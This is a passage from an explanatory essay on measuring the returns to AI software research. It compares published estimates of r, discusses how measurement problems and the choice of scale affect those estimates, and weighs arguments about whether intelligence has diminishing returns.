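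Their central estimate of r for computer chess is about 0.8, below the threshold. For computer vision it is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. They also studied reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, and two older kinds of software. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, and satisfiability solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

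Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to more recent AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They counted research papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared the growth in papers with published estimates of software progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports their central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9 and are highest for language models. The uncertainty is large in all three fields.

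| Field | Study | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and co-authors | 0.32 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 |
| Efficiency of AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 |
| Three fields of AI | Ho and Whitfill | 1.2–1.9 |
| Satisfiability solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 |
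| Computer chips | Bloom and co-authors | 5 |

Eth and Davidson get their range of 1 to 4 for AI software by adjusting estimates like these upwards. They think r could be up to twice as high once it includes improvements made after a model's main training, and up to twice as high again once it includes new abilities as well as efficiency. Both adjustments are judgements, and nobody has measured either.

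### An estimate for one company

Counting papers leaves out most of the work inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill made a second calculation from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They treated research input as a mixture of staff and computing power, weighted by each one's share of research spending.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Continuous rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.7-fold | 1.3 | 0.67 |
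| Staff | 2.3-fold | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| Software efficiency | 3-fold | 1.1 | – |

These figures give

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

The result is close enough to the threshold that a different estimate of how fast software is improving could move it across. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by a staff member at the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The next table changes this rate and keeps the other OpenAI figures.

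| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | r with fixed computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The last column shows r if AI researchers multiplied while computing power for experiments stayed the same. In the Cobb–Douglas case, only labour's contribution to research input would then grow, and labour has a weight of one third. This would divide r by three and also bring all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates based on paper counts below 1.

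The cut could be smaller or larger, depending on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates point in opposite directions, so they do not settle which column is more accurate.

### Problems with the inputs

Nobody knows exactly which research contributed to which improvement. Language models use residual connections, which pass information past layers of a network and were inspired largely by work in computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out that work, but counting all AI papers includes much that never helped language models. OpenAI also draws on academic research, which its staff numbers don't include. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise the estimate of r.

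The choice between a narrow and a broad measure of research effort matters most in a young field. The number of people working on the best chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on game-playing programs in general, because it starts from a smaller base. The narrow measure then gives a lower r for the same progress in the same programs.

Bloom and his co-authors had trouble matching research to results when they looked for cases to study. For example, good data exist on the falling price of light, but they left it out because they could not build a series that captured all the research behind it, which includes work on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The published estimates therefore come from fields where someone could make the match, and these fields may not be typical.

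Erdil and colleagues propose, as a basic test, that any measure of research input should explain progress better than a model in which research has no effect. They report that often no available measure passes. This does not show that research has no effect, because when progress is fairly smooth and the record is short, many different histories of research effort fit the record about equally well.

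Steady growth can also only be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β, not their separate values. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 fits steady growth as well as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.25, because r is 1.2 in both cases. But if AI took over the research and the first doubling took a year, the first pair would give a singularity after about 15 years and the second after about 29. Some earlier estimates of λ are above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than the estimates of λ and β.

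### Problems with the outputs

Progress in software is at least as hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate how much less computing power a newer model needs to match an older one, but companies often keep their training figures secret, and models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. Across the studies Epoch AI collected, the error bars for this improvement run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Small samples can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year.

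Some of the measured progress may also come from growth in computing power. The Transformer's advantage over an older design, the LSTM, grows with the size of the training run. The Transformer is the design behind today's language models. In one set of experiments, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing power to match it at a small scale, and 26 times as much at a scale 30 times larger. The Transformer's relative efficiency therefore roughly quadrupled without any new ideas. At the scale of recent large models, the same trend would give a gain of more than 20,000-fold, although this extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment.

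Software gains that come from running old ideas at larger scale would stop if computing power stopped growing. Suppose software improves tenfold a year, but half of the doublings come from such gains. With computing power fixed, the r of 2.0 in the table would fall to 1.0, even without a shortage of experiments.

Better training data may account for much of the rest. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of the computing power. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency depended on the larger model having been trained first, so the method does not by itself produce a more capable model than any built before. Automated researchers might still be good at improving data, for instance by building better practice tasks for new models.

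The faster estimates of software progress raise r, and the role of computing power lowers it. After weighing both, the essay's author thought a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still gave about a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in one year.

### The choice of scale

Progress can look steady, accelerating or diminishing depending on the units. Ord uses chess as an example. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and plays against an opponent that never improves. Ignoring draws, its odds of winning would grow tenfold every eight years, while its win rate would rise by less each year as it neared 100%.

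| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same program, but its lead in Elo points grows by the same amount every year, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its chance of winning shows sharply diminishing returns. The claim that chess programs improve "only linearly" therefore depends partly on measuring them in Elo, which is a logarithm of the odds.

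The choice of scale also changes r. Erdil and colleagues suggest a scale on which exponential growth in research input eventually gives exponential growth in output. That rules out Elo points but leaves many other scales. For example, if the odds grow exponentially, so does their square, and using the square instead would double r.

A is better measured by how much research AI can do, because the threshold of 1 applies when doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of AI researchers. Efficiency in running AI meets this condition, since it determines how many copies the same chips can run. But most of the data measure efficiency in training AI. Suppose that doubling training efficiency raises the research work AI can do by only 50%. An estimate of 1.4 would then be equivalent to about 0.8, which is below the threshold, so progress would slow. If doubling training efficiency instead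 tripled the research work, the equivalent would be about 2.2.

A change of scale can also decide whether growth counts as super-exponential. If A grows at a rate proportional to A·log A, its growth is super-exponential, but log A grows only exponentially. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because if A reaches infinity on some date, so does log A. But Ord warns that some popular measures could become infinite without much happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite once AI never failed a task of the kind METR tests, and such an AI might still be poor at learning on the job or at original work.

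### What past returns imply about later ones

Even a perfect measurement of r would cover only the range of technology that researchers have already passed through. Ord shows that no measurement over a finite range can prove or rule out a singularity unless one assumes a particular form for the equation, since strong returns could later weaken and slow growth could later become much faster. Ord still counts returns above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling and how short each round of improvement could become.

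One reason to expect r to fall, Tadepalli points out, is that AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data. Another is that r must be zero at the physical limits of what software can do on given hardware. Forethought's report argues that these limits are probably far above the first AI systems able to automate research, partly because training such systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up. So the sooner AI can take over research, the more likely r is to be above 1 when it does.

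Replacing human researchers with AI adds a different uncertainty. Jones designed the research equation for an economy whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply them by orders of magnitude within a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Real researchers must wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Philip Trammell has proposed an equation that limits how much work researchers can do in parallel, but its parameters are even harder to estimate.

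### Faster progress while inputs grow

AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research. Progress can speed up a great deal even when r is below 1, so these reports don't show that the loop has started to sustain itself.

Suppose r is 0.8 and a company's research input doubles every 12 months, so its software doubles every 15 months. The company then hires faster and buys more chips, so its research input starts doubling every 6 months and its software eventually doubles every 7.5 months. Progress is twice as fast although r is still 0.8, and it would slow again if the company stopped expanding.

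A single step in automation can have a similar effect. Suppose new AI tools triple the amount of research a company does. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 1.9 times as fast. If AI then did all the research on fixed hardware, with β at 0.75 and r therefore at 0.8, progress would slow, but so gradually that it would return to its old pace only after software had become 81 times as efficient. Progress would stay well above the old trend for a long time, even though the feedback loop was too weak to sustain it.

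Establishing that r is above 1 would require evidence that progress keeps accelerating while staff and computing power stay fixed, or a reliable way to separate their contributions. Tadepalli notes that leading developers report different statistics about how much AI speeds up their work, and that it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

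Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would now add more than further analysis of existing data. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much they improve the software. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, which would show how much a shortage of computing power would slow software progress. The most informative tests would need as much computing power as the largest training runs, so few organisations could run them.

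### Whether intelligence itself has diminishing returns

Estimates of r concern how much research it takes to improve AI. A separate dispute is about how useful the added intelligence would be. In March 2026, François Chollet, an AI researcher known for work on measuring AI's abilities, conjectured that intelligence has a natural maximum. Chollet called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared improving it to polishing a ball, which changes little once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. On this view, individual people are not yet at the limit, and machines have further advantages in speed and memory, but people can get many of those advantages from tools such as notes and computers.

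The economist Noah Smith discussed the conjecture and related arguments by others in a 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion. One argument is that some outcomes are partly random. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, someone who always bets on heads will be right 60% of the time, and no intelligence can do better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many real tasks have a similar limit and that trained people are already close to it. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than such people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events.

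In a chaotic system, more precise measurement brings diminishing returns even when nothing is random. Suppose small measurement errors in a weather forecast double every day. Measuring the weather a thousand times as precisely would then extend a reliable forecast by only about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement would add another ten. The investor Clifford Sosin argues more broadly that reasoning can fill the gaps between known facts, but new facts have to come from contact with the world.

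Smith thinks people may already be near the limit at some kinds of thinking, but gives three reasons why AI could still bring large gains.

- **Copying.** An economy can build more data centres and robots, but it cannot quickly produce more people. Each person could direct many machines even if none of them were smarter than a person.
- **Knowledge that nobody has written down.** The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. The skill is spread over many employees, who could not fully explain it. AI that processed data from sensors throughout a factory might find such tricks much faster.
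- **Patterns too complex for people.** Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of language with little success, yet language models write fluently. Other subjects, such as economics or the behaviour of plasma, may have regularities that AI could use and no person could grasp.

The last reason is also an objection to Chollet. Teams of people have to pass ideas to one another in words, so tools and teamwork may not give them access to patterns that no one can put into words. Eth and Davidson raise a different objection, that human intelligence is unlikely to be close to a maximum, because people are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science and already differ widely in ability.

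Smith observes that daily life and employment have changed little, although AI can now settle famous problems in mathematics, such as the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The small effect on daily life and employment is weak evidence for Chollet's view because it could have other causes. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions for the slow economic effect, and in Kording and Marinescu's model, scarce physical work limits output however useful intelligence is. The results in mathematics are more direct evidence about intelligence, and they suggest that the limit in that field is well above what people had achieved.

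Chollet's conjecture would not by itself stop the feedback loops in the growth models, because most of these models rely on adding AI workers rather than making them smarter. It would matter more if a large number of copies could not make up for limited ability. Ho and Whitfill write that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact. They suggest that greater intelligence might be worth far more in research than greater numbers, which would raise r, but also that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it.

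In the software loop, the returns to machine intelligence depend on how close people already are to the limit in AI research. AI agents can test a change to a program, quickly see whether it helps and try again, so much of this work is more like mathematics than election forecasting. Large training runs are an exception because their results can be hard to predict and take months to arrive.
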